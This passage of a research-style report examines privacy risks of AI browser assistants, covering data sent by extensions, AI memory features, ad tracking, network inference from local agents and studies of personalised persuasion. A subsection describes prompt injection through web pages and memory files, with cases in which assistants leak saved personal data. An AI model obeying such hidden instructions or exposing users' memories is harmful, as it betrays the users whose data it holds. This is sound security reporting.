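The researchers had asked for a summary on each of these pages, and a remote model needs the page to do that. None of the ten extensions recorded scrolling, clicks or page visits in the background, so the risk depends on how often someone uses the assistant and whether it sends more than it needs, as Merlin did with the form.

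However, an extension can start working without a click. Sider and Copilot responded automatically whenever the user searched on Google, and three others sometimes did. Sider, Monica and Merlin also sent their makers the user's Google search results, some of which Google may have chosen using its own data about that person.

### Data sent to analytics companies

Five of the nine extensions sent data to companies that measure how people use websites and apps.

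| Extension | Recipient | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Google Analytics | The user's questions, with user and chat identifiers |
| Sider | Google Analytics | User and chat identifiers |
| TinaMind | Google Analytics | User and chat identifiers |
| HARPA AI | Mixpanel | Page addresses and records of use |
| MaxAI | Mixpanel | Page addresses and records of use |

An identifier lets the recipient recognise the same person again. TinaMind sent its identifiers to an address on google.com, where Google can link them to the cookies it uses across its services. According to Vekaria and colleagues, an extension's maker could use this data to show people adverts based on their questions. The audit captured the data leaving the browser but did not test whether anyone used it for adverts.

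The Mixpanel data described in the paper consisted of events, such as viewing a page or asking a question, with identifiers and times. The university's article says that Mixpanel records everything a user does on the screen. Mixpanel sells such a recording service, but the paper's evidence is limited to these events.

Four extensions (Merlin, MaxAI, HARPA AI and Copilot) also sent earlier chats to their makers. HARPA AI and Copilot stored the complete chat history in the browser and sent all of it with every new question.

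### What the extensions remembered about an invented user

The researchers also tested whether the assistants built profiles of their users. They invented a rich man from southern California, born in the 1980s, who likes horse sports. They chose an unusual interest because most assistants would suggest hiking to anyone planning a holiday, but few would suggest polo.

They tested each assistant in four situations:

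- **No information.** They asked the test questions without revealing anything about the man.
- **Search.** They typed statements about him into Google or the assistant, such as that he lived in Beverly Hills or was born on 22 May 1989.
- **Browsing.** They visited ten pages, two for each of his five characteristics, without using the assistant.
- **Summaries.** They visited the same pages and had the assistant summarise each one.

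The researchers asked each assistant yes-or-no questions, such as "Am I rich?", then asked for three holiday activities and repeated the exercise in a new tab. They ran everything three times and kept the most common answer. The table shows how many of the five characteristics each assistant got right when asked about them one at a time.

| Extension | No information | Search | Browsing | Summaries |
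|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sider | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Monica | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| ChatGPT for Google | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Merlin | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| HARPA AI | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| MaxAI | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TinaMind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The high scores for search mostly measure memory. An assistant that has just read "I was born on May 22nd, 1989" doesn't have to infer much to say that the user was born in the 1980s. Vekaria and colleagues write that several assistants "infer" characteristics such as age and gender, but in this situation the user had disclosed nearly all of them.

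The browsing column is better evidence of inference from visited pages, but the effect it shows is much weaker. Only Merlin and MaxAI got more right after browsing than with no information. Merlin recognised only the interest in horses, and no longer did so in a new tab, so its answer may have come from the page that was open at the time. MaxAI recognised the man's age and interest. The results table shows that it still recognised both in a new tab, although the researchers write that its personalisation did not carry over.

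Sider and Monica answered yes when asked whether the man was born in the 1980s and whether he liked equestrian sports, before they had been given any information about him. Both also suggested an activity with horses for his holiday. Vekaria and colleagues suspect that the assistants treated the questions themselves as information about the user. If so, asking "Do I like equestrian sports?" was enough to add that interest to the profile.

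After the search test, both assistants also used the other three characteristics. In the published version, Vekaria and colleagues name only Monica and Sider as using all five characteristics in both the same chat and a new tab. The earlier version also named ChatGPT for Google and Copilot. A profile that carries over to a new tab can affect answers on any website the user opens there, including one unrelated to the page or question the profile came from.

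These results apply to the versions the researchers tested, such as Sider 4.35.0 and Merlin 7.3.2, and the makers may have changed their extensions since. The researchers published their software and estimate that each of their two main experiments takes about 45 minutes per extension, so someone could check a newer version in an afternoon.

### What AI browsers and their successors keep

An assistant built into a browser can collect pages continuously, not only when the user asks a question. OpenAI's browser, Atlas, did this for users who agreed. It launched for Mac on 21 October 2025 and closed on 9 August 2026 (Notebookcheck, 2026).

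Atlas users could turn on a feature called browser memories during setup or later. According to *ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI's help page on privacy settings, the company summarised the contents of pages on its servers as the user browsed, deleted the contents, and used the summaries to write memories. It deleted the summaries within seven days, but that limit did not apply to the memories. One example on the help page describes a user who regularly visits two websites to shop for specialty tea.

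OpenAI used filters intended to keep out government ID numbers, bank details, passwords, addresses, medical records and financial information, and it did not summarise certain sensitive sites. Its servers still received page contents, whereas Firefox sends only titles.

Users with macOS 26 could instead have pages summarised on their own machine, which kept the page contents off OpenAI's servers. OpenAI did not promise the same for the finished memories, which were tied to the user's account.

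Unlike Firefox as of May 2026, Atlas deleted the related memories when users deleted their browsing history. Retiring the browser made deletion less straightforward. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns former users that deleting ChatGPT chats does not delete Atlas memories, and that they shouldn't assume uninstalling Atlas or changing ChatGPT's memory settings does either. It refers them to a privacy request form or customer support, but does not say whether OpenAI has deleted the memories of people who never request it.

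OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* recommends a desktop app and a Chrome extension in place of Atlas. The app's browser keeps its cookies and logins separate from Chrome's and normally asks before using a new website, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The Chrome extension can access much more because it can work with the user's existing tabs and logged-in accounts.

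ChatGPT also has an optional Mac feature, Computer History, which covers activity in apps and on websites. IT Brief Australia reports that the feature excludes private browsing and does not take screenshots or record sound. It saves its memories as plain-text files on the user's Mac, so anyone with access to the files can read them without special software.

When people use Gemini with Chrome, Google says the information it collects includes the page's address and "page context." Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but users can shorten or lengthen this period.

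| Feature | Default | Processing and storage | How long the company or device keeps data | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas browser memories (until August 2026) | Off until the user opted in | OpenAI's servers summarised pages, or the user's Mac if they chose this | Page contents until summarised, summaries for up to 7 days | Deleting the browsing history also deleted related memories |
| ChatGPT Computer History | Off until the user opts in | The Mac stores event files and memories | Event files for up to 48 hours, memories until the user deletes them | The user can delete single items, recent periods or everything |
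| Gemini used with Chrome | Google keeps activity | Google collects page context and addresses | 18 months, unless the user changes this | The user can delete activity or turn off "Keep Activity" |

ChatGPT's general memory is separate from these features. According to OpenAI, it draws on chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026) reports that a newer version automatically builds a profile that can include things the user never typed, and that OpenAI admits users can't see all of it.

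A study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories found that the AI had initiated most of them and that they often contained personal or psychological information, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026). The finding concerns chats rather than browsing, and it doesn't show that the psychological statements were accurate.

### Trackers in chat services

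The extensions in the 2025 audit came mostly from small companies, but trackers are common in the best-known AI services too. In the September 2026 paper *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues), researchers at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, analysed the websites of nine of these services and the Android apps of the eight that had one.

All nine services used at least one outside advertising or tracking service, and the researchers identified 44 outside organisations. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps gave outside services material from people's conversations, such as the address or title of a chat, the user's question or a screenshot, often with a lasting user identifier.

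A chat title can reveal as much as a memory, because it summarizes what somebody asked about. On some services, the conversation's address can reveal more, because anyone who has it, including a tracker, can read the whole conversation without logging in.

Some outside services became active only after the user accepted non-essential cookies, so refusing those cookies reduces the tracking. The researchers reported the problems to the companies and to European data protection authorities.

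They link this tracking to the arrival of advertising in AI services. They cite a Reuters report that OpenAI tested adverts with Criteo, an advertising company, among US users of the free version of ChatGPT in early 2026.

### A cookie that links shopping sites to ChatGPT accounts

Adverts also give an AI company a reason to learn what its users do elsewhere. A shop that advertises on ChatGPT wants to know whether people who saw the advert later bought something. To measure this, advertisers add a small piece of OpenAI's code, often called a pixel, to their own websites. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, traced how this code can connect a visit to a ChatGPT account:

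1. While someone is using ChatGPT, their browser creates a random identifier. OpenAI's server returns a signed token that ties the identifier to the account.
2. The browser sends the token to OpenAI's advertising server, which stores the identifier in a cookie called `__obi`. The cookie lasts for a year.
3. When the person visits an advertiser's website, the browser loads OpenAI's code and sends the cookie with the request.

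Browsers block most of OpenAI's cookies on other companies' websites, but OpenAI configured this cookie to work there. OpenAI's code has an option to send data without cookies, but using it doesn't prevent the link, because the browser already sent the cookie when it fetched the code.

Buchodi tested this on a phone and found that 12 commercial websites, including Wayfair, Coursera and HelloFresh, sent the same identifier to OpenAI. Buchodi also examined several months of traffic from 1,029 site names with the pixel. Of 932 tokens, 736 belonged to ChatGPT accounts and 196 to devices where nobody was logged in.

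OpenAI's code removes the part of an address that usually contains search terms, and none of the 23,929 addresses in the data included it. The rest of an address can still be sensitive. Some of the addresses that reached OpenAI were for pages about a medical condition and help with debt, and for a form for people seeking legal action.

The code can also collect contact details from the advertiser's page, including those a visitor types into a form. Buchodi counted 685 events in which the code had gathered such details itself and 255 in which the advertiser had supplied them. The code hashes names, email addresses and phone numbers, turning each into a fixed string of characters. The same email address always produces the same string, so a company that already has a user's address can still find the match. OpenAI's code sends postcodes and cities unhashed, but it has a list of fields it must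 not collect, such as passwords, card numbers and diagnoses.

According to Buchodi, OpenAI asks for consent to analytics and marketing separately, and its cookie policy classifies `__obi` as an analytics cookie. Every token in the data recorded consent to analytics, so someone who accepted analytics and refused marketing would apparently still get the cookie. On 14 September, Buchodi asked OpenAI whether this was true and why it classified the cookie as analytics. OpenAI's support team replied that it would share the observations internally, but answered neither question.

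Buchodi observed the link in Chrome on Android and did not test Chrome on computers. The link doesn't work on iPhones, where browsers block this kind of cookie. Only about one ChatGPT session in five produced a token.

The title of Buchodi's article also overstates the evidence. The traffic shows that OpenAI's advertising system receives data about these visits and could match them to an account, but not that ChatGPT uses them in its answers or adds them to its memories.

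## Does running everything locally stop the leaks?

Running everything locally stops the biggest leak but not the others. If the history, the model and the profile all stay on the user's machine, no AI company receives page titles, page contents or memories. But the machine still fetches web pages over someone else's network, and other people and programs may be able to read its files.

What a network observer can learn depends on the AI assistant's task. The assistant can write a profile from an existing history without an internet connection, but it has to go online to answer a question by searching the web, and it may open far more sites for one question than a person would.

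### What an internet provider can see

A research agent is a program in which a language model plans a search, opens pages and writes a report. Some people run one on their own computer so that no company sees their questions. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a question someone watching the network could still infer.

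The observer in their study sees only the network metadata that encryption leaves visible: the site names, the order and time of visits, and the amount of data. This observer could be an internet provider, an employer, a VPN company or whoever controls the home router. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) lists router monitoring among the known ways of spying on a partner. Jeong and colleagues assume the user has no VPN and does not use the newer protocols that encrypt site names.

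The agents visited about 70 to 140 sites per question in quick succession, which makes their traffic easy to pick out. The highest figure includes advertising and tracking servers that the pages contacted. If an agent browses from a company's servers instead, the observer sees only a connection to that company, but the company receives the question.

### Reconstructing the question

The attacker first runs an agent on public questions and records which sites it visits. The attacker then shows a language model five examples, each a list of sites with the question that led to it, and asks the model to guess the question behind a new list. In one example, the list contains the sites of a Hong Kong children's charity, UNICEF and an American medical library, and the question is about how babies develop in East Asia.

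Jeong and colleagues tested this on 20 questions and had GPT-4 rate how well each guess matched the original, from 0 to 1. The guesses averaged 0.77 for having the same aim and 0.735 for needing the same kind of source. These two ratings are the basis for the paper's claim that the attack recovers "over 73%" of the functional and domain knowledge in a prompt. The guesses scored lower on the subject itself, at 0.52.

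The 73% is therefore a similarity rating, not the share of questions the attacker got right. On a separate overall rating, the guesses averaged only 0.415, just above the 0.1 to 0.4 range that the rating instructions describe as "only loosely connected". An observer would often learn that someone was looking for medical advice, which may be enough to embarrass them, but would less often learn exactly what they had asked.

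The 73% is also close to the best case. The first two ratings fell to 0.54 and 0.59 with a different agent, Browser-Use, and were 0.585 and 0.615 on a harder set of questions.

Replacing the agent's GPT-4 models with open models that people can run themselves made almost no difference (0.735 and 0.745), because the agent still had to visit the sites. The attacker doesn't need a powerful model. Gemma 3 4B, which can run on an ordinary laptop, scored 0.675 and 0.670.

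The researchers then hid part of the traffic from the attacker. They also had a language model rate the agent's report when it used only that share of the sites.

| Share of sites visible | Same aim | Same kind of source | Quality of the agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.770 | 0.735 | 8.55 |
| 60% | 0.765 | 0.730 | 8.54 |
| 20% | 0.725 | 0.695 | 8.60 |
| 10% | 0.610 | 0.555 | 8.54 |
| 5% | 0.530 | 0.455 | 8.32 |
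| 2% | 0.345 | 0.410 | 7.65 |

Hiding 80% of the sites barely weakened the attack. The last row is also a rough guide to how well a poorly informed guess can score, since 2% of about 70 sites is only one or two. Adding visit times did not consistently help the attacker, so most of the information was in the site names.

### Inferring traits from invented users

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether a week of traffic reveals what a person is like. They created synthetic personas with 32 traits each, such as age, religion, job and the Big Five. For each persona they picked five traits, and GPT-4o wrote 21 to 35 questions meant to reveal them. An agent researched the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed all 32 traits from the names of the sites the agent visited.

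For the 35 personas in the test, the model usually recovered 12 to 14 traits, and 19 at most. A trait counted as recovered if the guess scored above 0.7 for similarity, which is generous for some traits. An age guess passed if it was less than nine years off, and an income guess passed if it was less than $60,000 off. For the Big Five personality traits, a guess one level off on a five-level scale appears to score 0.75, so guessing "average" would pass for everyone except people at the two extremes.

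The attack scored highest on health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90). The personas appear to describe Americans, most of whom have insurance and have never served in the military, so guessing the most common answer for each trait would also score well. Jeong and colleagues do not report how many traits such guesses would recover. No Big Five trait was among the 15 that the attack inferred best.

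The category averages are hard to reconcile with these scores. Thirteen of the 16 demographic traits averaged 0.66 or more, yet the paper reports a demographic average of 0.45. One calculation may count unanswered traits as zero while the other leaves them out.

The use of synthetic personas is a bigger limitation. GPT-4o had to put clues to the five chosen traits into the questions, but a real person may go a week without looking up anything related to their religion or income. Real traffic also includes work, errands for other people and passing curiosity. As with the invented phone logs, stereotypes that the two models share could inflate the scores. The test suggests that site names can reveal traits when the questions contain clues, but it doesn't show how many traits an internet provider could infer about a real customer.

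### Decoys and fewer sites

One defence is to have the agent research decoy questions at the same time as the real one. For example, it might hide a question about recognising depression in a friend by also comparing yoga and meditation for better sleep. With five decoys, the attacker's scores fell by an average of 29% across the study's six similarity measures. The rating for the same aim fell from 0.77 to 0.565, so the attacker still learned something.

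Using five decoys also means researching six questions to answer one. Shuffling all the sites into a random order raised the attacker's scores, although it should have made the attack harder, and the reason is not obvious.

For traits, the researchers wrote decoys that suited a persona unlike the user. Accuracy fell by 24% for work-related traits, 8% for demographic traits, and 4% for psychological and political traits, but did not change for habits and lifestyle.

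Visiting fewer sites looks like a better tradeoff than adding decoys. According to the table above, an agent that used only a tenth of its usual sites would reveal about as little as one with five decoys, and its reports would be just as good. Jeong and colleagues suggest that agents rely more on large general sites, such as Wikipedia, or on what the model learned in training. They consider network-level protection such as a VPN the only robust safeguard, although the VPN company could then see the site names.

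### Other people who use the device

Anyone who can unlock a computer can usually open the browser's history page. In Firefox they can also open the settings page that lists the memories. A password does little to stop a partner who knows it, and *Talking about privacy always feels like opening a can of worms* (2026) cites survey evidence that many couples give each other access to their devices, though rarely without conditions.

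In an October 2019 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age* (2020), 34% of American adults with a partner said they had looked through that partner's phone without the partner's knowledge. The survey did not cover browsing histories or AI profiles.

Sharing an AI account creates a similar problem. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared accounts for services such as ChatGPT, and interviewed 36 people. Many changed what they did because others could see their chats. Three interviewees could not say how many people used the account, including one who owned it. The survey included only people who shared accounts, so it doesn't show how common sharing is.

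An assistant may not know who is typing. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, found that assistants designed for one person can show that person's stored information to others, or mistake someone else's words for the user's. On a shared laptop, one person's searches about arthritis could therefore end up in another person's profile.

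### Malicious software

Infostealers are malicious programs that copy passwords, login cookies and other files from a computer and send them to criminals. Victims often install them thinking they are getting pirated software or game cheats. According to *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026), criminals have shared more than 110 million infostealer logs in the past five years, each a bundle of data from an infected machine. Ruellan studied 53,896 logs from the summer of 2025, which included browsing histories and lists of the victims' files.

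Somé and Durumeric (2025) found in *User Profiles* that Firefox, Safari and Chromium-based browsers encrypt saved passwords on disk but leave history and bookmarks readable. As of March 2026, Firefox did not encrypt its memories either.

Criminals have already stolen an AI assistant's memory from a user's own computer. In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock described an infostealer infection that copied files, including the memory file, from OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own machines (The Hacker News, 2026). The malware collected the files in a broad sweep and did not specifically target OpenClaw. Hudson Rock called the files "a blueprint of the user's life" but did not publish the memory file's contents, writing only that they "likely" included daily activities and private messages.

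Encryption helps, but it doesn't protect data that the user has unlocked. Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores its text on the device. The first version kept the text in an unencrypted database, and Willison (2024) warned that malware could "target a single file with huge amounts of valuable information".

Microsoft delayed Recall by almost a year. It then encrypted the data, required users to prove their identity before viewing it, and turned the feature off by default, according to Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*. The researcher Alexander Hagenah has since released a tool that copies the data after the user logs in to Recall, TechSpot reported. Microsoft says this is not a vulnerability, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

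### Browser extensions

Extensions normally can't open the file where Firefox keeps its memories, but with permission they can read the browsing history, and whoever receives that history can build a new profile from it. An extension with access to every site can also record pages as the user opens them. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) found that 35.2% of the extensions it covered asked for such broad access.

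A researcher known as Q Continuum monitored the traffic of Chrome extensions and found 287 that sent out browsing history or search results. They had 37.4 million users in total, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 300 Malicious Chrome Extensions Caught Leaking or Stealing User Data*. ThaiCERT's *Over 300 Chrome Extensions Found Secretly Harvesting User Data* (2026) reported in February that at least 153 began sending data immediately after installation. The user total counts a person once for each extension they installed, and some of the extensions needed the data for a feature they offered. But Q Continuum also set a trap and saw four outside programs connect to it, which suggests that someone was using the leaked data.

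ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2026) reports that the security company LayerX found 82 browser extensions, with more than 6.5 million users, whose privacy policies disclosed that they shared or sold user data. SecurityWeek reports that LayerX also found 30 malicious extensions posing as AI assistants, 15 of which copied text from Gmail.

### Backups and synchronised copies

A backup of the user's files may include the browser's folder, which holds the history and the profile. If the user deletes a memory, older backups will still contain it. Synchronisation sends the history to the user's other devices, so a tablet that a child uses may show pages from a parent's laptop. As of May 2026, Firefox did not synchronise memories.

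No one seems to have documented a case of someone stealing an AI profile from a backup. The nearest case involving synchronised accounts comes from domestic abuse research that Song and colleagues cite. A survivor said that an ex-husband had logged into the survivor's Google account to track their location. That login could also have let him see any history saved in the account.

### Web pages that manipulate the assistant

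A language model reads a web page and its user's instructions as the same kind of text, so someone can hide instructions in a page that the assistant may follow. This technique is called prompt injection. Running the model on the user's own machine does not remove this weakness. To leak a memory, the assistant also needs a way to send text out, such as opening a web address or filling in a form, so an assistant without internet access is much safer.

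The security company Tenable found such a flaw in Google's Gemini. A malicious website could add searches to a person's Chrome history, and Gemini could treat those searches as instructions when it read the history to personalise its answers. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Gemini could then reveal saved personal information or the person's location. Google has since fixed the flaw.

Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven weaknesses in ChatGPT, some of which could expose memories and past chats. OpenAI had fixed only some of them by November 2025 (Mitchell, 2025, *Seven ChatGPT flaws expose user data to attack, Tenable warns*). Both cases involve assistants that run on company servers and are researchers' demonstrations, not known thefts.

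*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested assistants on simulated banking tasks. Most refused to reveal passwords but could still leak other personal data they had seen during a task. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that hostile text saved in an assistant's memory files could affect later sessions, although the attacks' success varied widely between models.

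An assistant can also reveal a memory when nobody is attacking it. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that, while drafting an email to John's manager, mentions that John is talking to other companies about a job.

### Losing the profile compared with losing the history

A stolen profile can do more damage than a stolen history because it is short enough to read without any tools. Suppose Firefox has read 3,000 visits with titles averaging eight words. The titles total 24,000 words, many of them from headlines, login pages and repeats. A profile of fifty ten-word memories has only 500 words and takes two or three minutes to read.

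The profile also contains conclusions already drawn from the history. Someone reading Daniel's history would have to notice a few relevant records among thousands to learn that he may have separated from Laura Brandt. The profile could contain that inference in one line. The inference could also be wrong, and a reader who has only the profile can't check it against the visits.

However, a history holds far more detail than a profile. Nadia's history has her email address, the page about mortgage rates and the time of every visit, none of which is in her profile. Extra detail helped the attacker in Jeong and colleagues' study, where the overall rating of the guesses rose from 0.415 to 0.600 when the attacker saw full page addresses instead of site names. A thief who has the history can also produce a profile from it, whereas a profile isn't enough to rebuild the history.

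Language models have made that first step much easier. Ruellan notes that there are too many stolen logs for people to read, and used a language model to work out how each victim got the malware. A similar program could summarise the victims' browsing. At the prices in the JPMorganChase shopping study, a model could read 24,000 words for less than 20 cents.

The profile's brevity therefore matters most when someone has only a few minutes to read it, as a suspicious partner might, or when an attacker can extract only a little text, as in a prompt injection. An infostealer that copies the whole Firefox folder gets both files, so the profile mainly adds what the user told the assistant and any conclusions drawn from pages the user has since deleted from their history.

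## Who could misuse such a profile, and with what effect?

Nobody appears to have documented an advertiser, employer, political campaign or seller misusing a profile that a browser assistant wrote. The documented cases involve raw browsing data, Facebook data and the interest categories that data brokers sell, and they show what the same organisations might try with a fuller profile. Messages tailored to such a profile would probably be easier to resist than is commonly feared. The largest experiment on personalised messages suggests that they work only slightly better than ordinary ones, and a profile inferred from web pages would probably add even less.

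### Advertisers

An advertiser rarely needs to hold the profile itself, because it can pay an advertising network to reach people in a category such as "luxury vehicle enthusiasts", or buy browsing data, which the antivirus company Avast used to sell.

Targeting by interest is ordinary business. There is less evidence of advertisers using browsing to target people by personality, but Microsoft owns a patent on a way to do it. Kohli, Kosinski and Radlinski (2019), in *Personality aggregation and web browsing*, take advantage of the fact that some online personality tests put the user's scores in the address of the results page. The method works as follows:

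1. A browser toolbar records the addresses that consenting users visit, without their identities.
2. Software searches these records for addresses that look like test results, for example because they contain at least five numbers in a plausible range.
3. For every other website, the software averages the scores of the visitors who took a test, once there are enough of them.
4. A random forest trained on these records predicts scores for other websites.
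5. An advertising system chooses adverts for each website according to its score.

An advertiser who targets a website by its average score learns nothing about any one visitor, and everyone on the site can get the same adverts. This is better for privacy, but the targeting is crude because the average is a poor guide to individual visitors. The Microsoft patent also covers recommendations based on the combined scores of all the sites a user visits, which would amount to a personal profile. Microsoft wanted to protect the idea, but the patent is not evidence that the company used it.

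If someone has taken such a test, their browsing history may contain their measured trait scores, so a person who copies the history would not need to infer them.

Language models make personality targeting cheaper, because they can write a separate advert for each type of person. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 400 people chose between adverts written by a language model and by human experts, all aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism. They chose the model's adverts about as often as the experts' (51.1% against 48.9%). This shows that a model can replace the human writer, but not that adverts matched to personality work better than ordinary ones.

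### Employers

An employer may already have its staff's browsing records, because it controls the computers and the network. In 2015, Alahmadi, Legg and Nurse proposed in *Using Internet Activity Profiling for Insider-threat Detection* that employers use such records to spot workers who might steal data or sabotage systems.

The software counts the words on each website's home page that belong to categories such as work, money or social life. It converts these counts into Big Five scores using correlations from an earlier study of bloggers. An employee's profile is the average of the scores of the sites they visit, and the software flags the employee as a potential threat if a key trait rises rapidly.

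Using these correlations to flag possible insider threats has two problems. The correlations describe what people with certain traits write, whereas the employee is only reading. Personality also changes slowly, so a sudden shift in browsing is more likely to reflect a new project, a house move or an illness than a change in personality. The reported results concern the link between a website's words and personality traits, so they give little evidence about whether a flag would catch a real insider. Alahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that traits alone don't indicate a threat, and warn that the monitoring could breach employees' privacy rights.

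An employer would probably learn more from interests than from traits. In the invented profile of Daniel, for example, a line such as "Interviewing for a job with Marcus Hale" would matter to his manager regardless of his conscientiousness score.

### Political campaigns

*Who Do Parties Target?* concludes that digital targeting of voters is now nearly universal, based on 2.5 million Facebook and Instagram adverts from 113 national elections in 95 countries between 2020 and 2022. Campaigns usually choose an audience on the platform, which holds the detailed data, without seeing any individual voter's profile.

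The best-known exception is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. According to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), it obtained data from 50 million Facebook users to target adverts during the 2016 US presidential election. The data collection is well documented, but there is little good evidence of how the adverts affected votes. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) explains why such effects are hard to prove. Campaigns don't normally show their adverts to a random half of an audience, so researchers can't easily separate an advert's effect from the views its audience already held.

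### Sellers who set prices

A seller could use a profile to estimate how much someone would pay. A recent search for a last-minute flight is more useful here than a personality score, because it shows that the person is in a hurry.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the most direct evidence that companies can use browsing history to set individual prices. In July 2024 it ordered several companies to provide documents about firms that help sellers set such prices. In January 2025 its staff reported that details such as a person's location or browser history "can be frequently used" to charge people different prices for the same goods.

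The examples in the FTC staff's main report on surveillance pricing are all hypothetical, according to the law firm BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025). The published summaries are heavily redacted and contain no finding on whether anyone broke the law, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study*. The findings therefore suggest that sellers have the tools to raise prices using browsing history, but don't show how often they do so or by how much. The FTC has since warned businesses that changing prices based on an analysis of a customer's personal data could violate consumer law, as CBS News reported in *FTC says "personalized pricing" based on consumer data could violate the law* (August 2026).

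### Partners and governments

An abusive partner needs only the password or an unlocked laptop to read the profile. The Pew survey suggests that secretly checking a partner's phone is common. Nobody appears to have measured how often people read a partner's AI profile, but one could expose someone who is planning to leave. That person may search for flats in another city and then clear their browsing history. If the assistant has already written "Compares one-bedroom flats in Leeds" and stores its memories separately from the history, as Firefox did in May 2026, the partner can still read that entry.

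A government could seize a device or order a company to hand over what it stores. It could also target people without doing either. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, aimed Facebook adverts at American ethnic groups by selecting interests that stood in for ethnicity. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* cites a later survey in which voters from the targeted group were less likely than others to notice misinformation in these adverts or to report them. This is good evidence that a state-linked group used inferred characteristics, although they came from Facebook's categories and not from anyone's browser.

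### Do matched messages persuade better?

Cögendez and colleagues, who inferred traits from ChatGPT logs, give personalised messaging as their example of misuse. The best-known evidence that such messaging can work comes from *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), which reports three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers estimated people's traits from their digital footprints and matched adverts to their extraversion or openness. Matched adverts produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

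These are relative increases. If 10 in every 10,000 viewers would have bought the product anyway, a 50% increase raises that to 15. The extra sales are valuable to a company selling to millions, but the adverts don't change what almost all viewers do. Facebook's system also helps decide who sees each advert, so the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the wording.

Early tests of personalised persuasion by language models gave mixed results. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, adverts that GPT-3 wrote to match people's Big Five traits raised the price those people were willing to pay for a trip to Rome by $117. But another review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes a political experiment in which GPT-4 tailored its messages to up to nine personal attributes and did no better than with one good generic message.

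#### A large effect in debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports the strongest recent evidence that personalisation aids persuasion. Its 900 participants took part in short debates, and in some of them GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4% of the time.

The paper also reports this result as an 81.2% increase in the odds that people agreed more with their opponent after the debate. Odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4%. The 95% interval for the increase, 26% to 161%, corresponds to probabilities of about 56% to 72%.

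The result compares GPT-4 with access to personal information to a human debater, so it combines the effect of the information with any advantage GPT-4 has over a human in an argument, such as writing faster or knowing more facts.

#### A small effect in the largest experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, separated the two by comparing AI with AI. In three experiments, 19 language models tried to change the minds of 76,977 British adults, each on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after.

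The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave the model the participant's starting opinion and explanation of it, trained the model on conversations that included this kind of information and nine facts such as age and political party, or used a second model with the same information to pick the most persuasive reply. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point.

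Other techniques mattered more. Telling the model to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that techniques making the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. On this evidence, someone who wants to change political opinions would gain more from a model that produces many plausible claims than from a profile of each voter.

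Personalisation may add so little partly because a conversation already reveals a good deal about the person. Even without background information, the model can respond to the objections they raise in each reply.

#### Why the smaller experiments disagree

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested both single messages and conversations in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school education with 1,819. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of AI persuasion or to a control group. All four kinds moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, but messages tailored to a person's traits and beliefs were not clearly better than one generic message.

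The experiments could reliably detect only differences of two points or more. A real effect of 0.43 points would have been too small for them to detect reliably, so their result is compatible with that of Hackenburg and colleagues.

Targeting can work better when campaigners test their messages first. Argyle and colleagues describe a study in which Tappin and colleagues tested many messages and used machine learning to choose the most persuasive one for each group. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, these targeted messages did up to 70% better than the best single message. The method relies on evidence of what has already persuaded similar people, rather than on a theory of what an open or anxious person wants to hear.

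#### Messages matched to personality

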